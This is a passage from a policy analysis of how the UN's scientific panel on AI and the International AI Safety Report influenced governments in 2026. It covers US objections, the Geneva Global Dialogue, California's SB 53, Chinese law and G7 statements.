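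Ukraine objected to Andrei Neznamov because of his post at a state-owned Russian bank. Of the four countries that voted against or abstained, only the United States is on record as rejecting the Panel itself.

The Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the American objections. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also criticised the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members.

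The complaint about authority doesn't apply well to the Panel, because it can't regulate anything and no government has to act on its findings. Members from China and Russia hold three of the Panel's 40 seats and have no veto. The complaint applies somewhat better to the Global Dialogue, though the Dialogue can't bind anyone either. The complaint about selection is stronger, because the UN hasn't explained how it weighed its criteria, although Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates.

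The United States already had doubts under the Biden administration. In April 2024, Lynch reported on a confidential paper in which the administration called proposals for new UN panels and funds "premature". The administration warned that a scientific panel might struggle to reach consensus on technical questions and could be counterproductive, but it wanted the UN to have some role. In March 2024, the United States led negotiations on a General Assembly resolution on AI that more than 120 countries co-sponsored.

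The Trump administration's objection is more basic. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025). A year later, the United States declined to back the second edition of the Safety Report, which China, Britain and the European Union all supported. The first edition had listed the US Department of Commerce among its supporters. Bengio confirmed the refusal and said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The administration has not given a public reason. It may have disliked the content, or it may simply have been withdrawing from international agreements, as it did with the Paris climate agreement.

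For some time, China has wanted the UN to have a large role. In 2024 one of its diplomats said the UN should be "the main channel for AI governance". China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. In a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, speakers noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined.

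### What governments took up in Geneva

Governments were supposed to recommend policy at the Global Dialogue, which met on 6 and 7 July. It was open to every UN member, and 163 countries sent delegations, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026).

The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) shows that the Panel presented its findings in an hour-long session straight after the opening ceremony and before the ministers' segment. The slot was prominent, but delegations had had the report for only five days, and many had probably already drafted their speeches.

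IISD (2026), a sustainable development institute, lists Guterres's four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He also asked for controls on autonomous weapons and for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. Neither request can have come from the Panel's findings, because its mandate excludes military uses and it has no figure for AI's total environmental impact.

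The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the Dialogue, later published a summary with four areas of "emerging convergence". In the first two, quoted in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they write that countries need capacity, "not access alone", and that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who can develop and govern AI. The UN report makes much the same point in a section on why the AI divide is "not just about access".

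Governments had asked for much the same thing before the report existed, so the similarity may not be a sign of influence. China did so at the February vote. In the six months of consultations before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The Panel may have given governments better figures and wording for a demand they already had.

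The more immediate problem for some governments is that they lack trained staff or enough computers. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress on commitments that governments had already made.

A ranking can exaggerate the disagreement, because a government that puts capacity first may put safety a close second. Capacity and safety also overlap. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that existing safeguards may miss local forms of misuse, such as mobile-money scams in East Africa. A country needs its own testers to find such problems, so money for capacity would also pay for safety.

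Several participants in the closed discussion thought the UN report had widened the UN's attention from capacity-building to include safety and security. This is only the impression of a few anonymous people, but if they are right, the change is better evidence of the report's influence than the summary's wording, because governments weren't already putting safety first.

The United States took part at a working level. A White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. The European Union's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil society groups called the meeting a "welcome beginning" and recommended changes for the next one.

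### Traces in laws and summit texts

A government can cite a report to support a decision it has already made. Showing that the report caused the decision requires evidence that officials would otherwise have chosen differently, such as a draft that changed after they read it. Researchers could measure the effect of a briefing on Brazilian mayors because they briefed some mayors and not others. Every government received the UN report on the same morning, so there is no comparison group.

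California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the clearest example of a government using scientists' reports. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, as the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* explains. According to Tanner and colleagues, the act's public reporting provisions cover four categories of risk and draw on both the Safety Report and California's own report on frontier AI.

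Both reports came out early enough to have influenced SB 53. The first full edition of the Safety Report was published in January 2025 and the California report in June, and Governor Newsom signed the law in September. But the legislature had passed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, which Newsom vetoed, so legislators wanted a law before the full Safety Report came out. The two reports probably affected the design of SB 53 more than the decision to legislate. An international group assessed the evidence and a local one turned it into policy advice, which is one way the rule against recommendations can work in practice.

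The Safety Report may also have influenced policy in China. Participants in the closed discussion said that its three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and guide later work on tracking those risks. If so, Chinese officials found the categories useful, but they may not share Bengio's concerns. The participants disagreed about whether China's policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously without evidence of AGI.

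Summits provide weaker evidence that governments have used the reports. The Safety Report's second edition came out just before the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* describes a discussion of how to turn the report's findings into practical policy tools. Common Dreams reported that Guterres said policy "cannot be built on guesswork", but politicians can agree with that without changing any policy.

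Over a decade, the G7's statements about AI went from enthusiasm to concern about safety, and then back to messages about prosperity, according to an analysis in Lawfare. The evidence on several risks became stronger during the later part of that period, so it can't have been the main influence on their tone.

In June 2026, G7 leaders called for age-appropriate AI products for children and for joint action against AI-made child abuse material. Both assessments document the harm from such material well, but the UN report came out two weeks after the leaders met. The Safety Report could have contributed to their call, though its influence would be hard to separate from that of child protection groups, which had their own evidence.

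### Decisions that came through other channels

The UN report played no part in the American government's decision in mid-June to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5. The government restored access on 30 June, the night before the Panel's launch, according to the Al Jazeera correspondent there. The Safety Report had been out since February, but the administration had declined to back it, and there is no obvious sign that it influenced the decision.

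The suspension affected other countries more directly than anything they agreed in Geneva. Many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. The Panel had warned about this sort of dependence. A government that had lost access for two weeks would know about the problem without reading an expert report, but the Panel's figures might help it explain the problem to a finance ministry.

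The European Union was finalising a 16-month delay to its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems when its representative in Geneva warned against a "race to the bottom". The Act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August. A delay can be sensible if companies and regulators aren't ready, but this one shows that a speech in favour of science is a poor guide to what a government will do.

In these cases, governments seem to have responded to security, trade and domestic pressure. Expert reports may still matter by changing what officials regard as a normal concern, but that effect would take longer to appear in laws and be harder to trace. The UN report had been out for only five months by early December 2026, less time than most countries need to pass a law.

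The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and will draw on the Panel's first comprehensive report, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The General Assembly has not yet asked the Dialogue to meet again after that, but the Panel's members serve until February 2029. The Panel leaves policy to the Dialogue, which will not meet during most of the Panel's last two years unless governments extend it.
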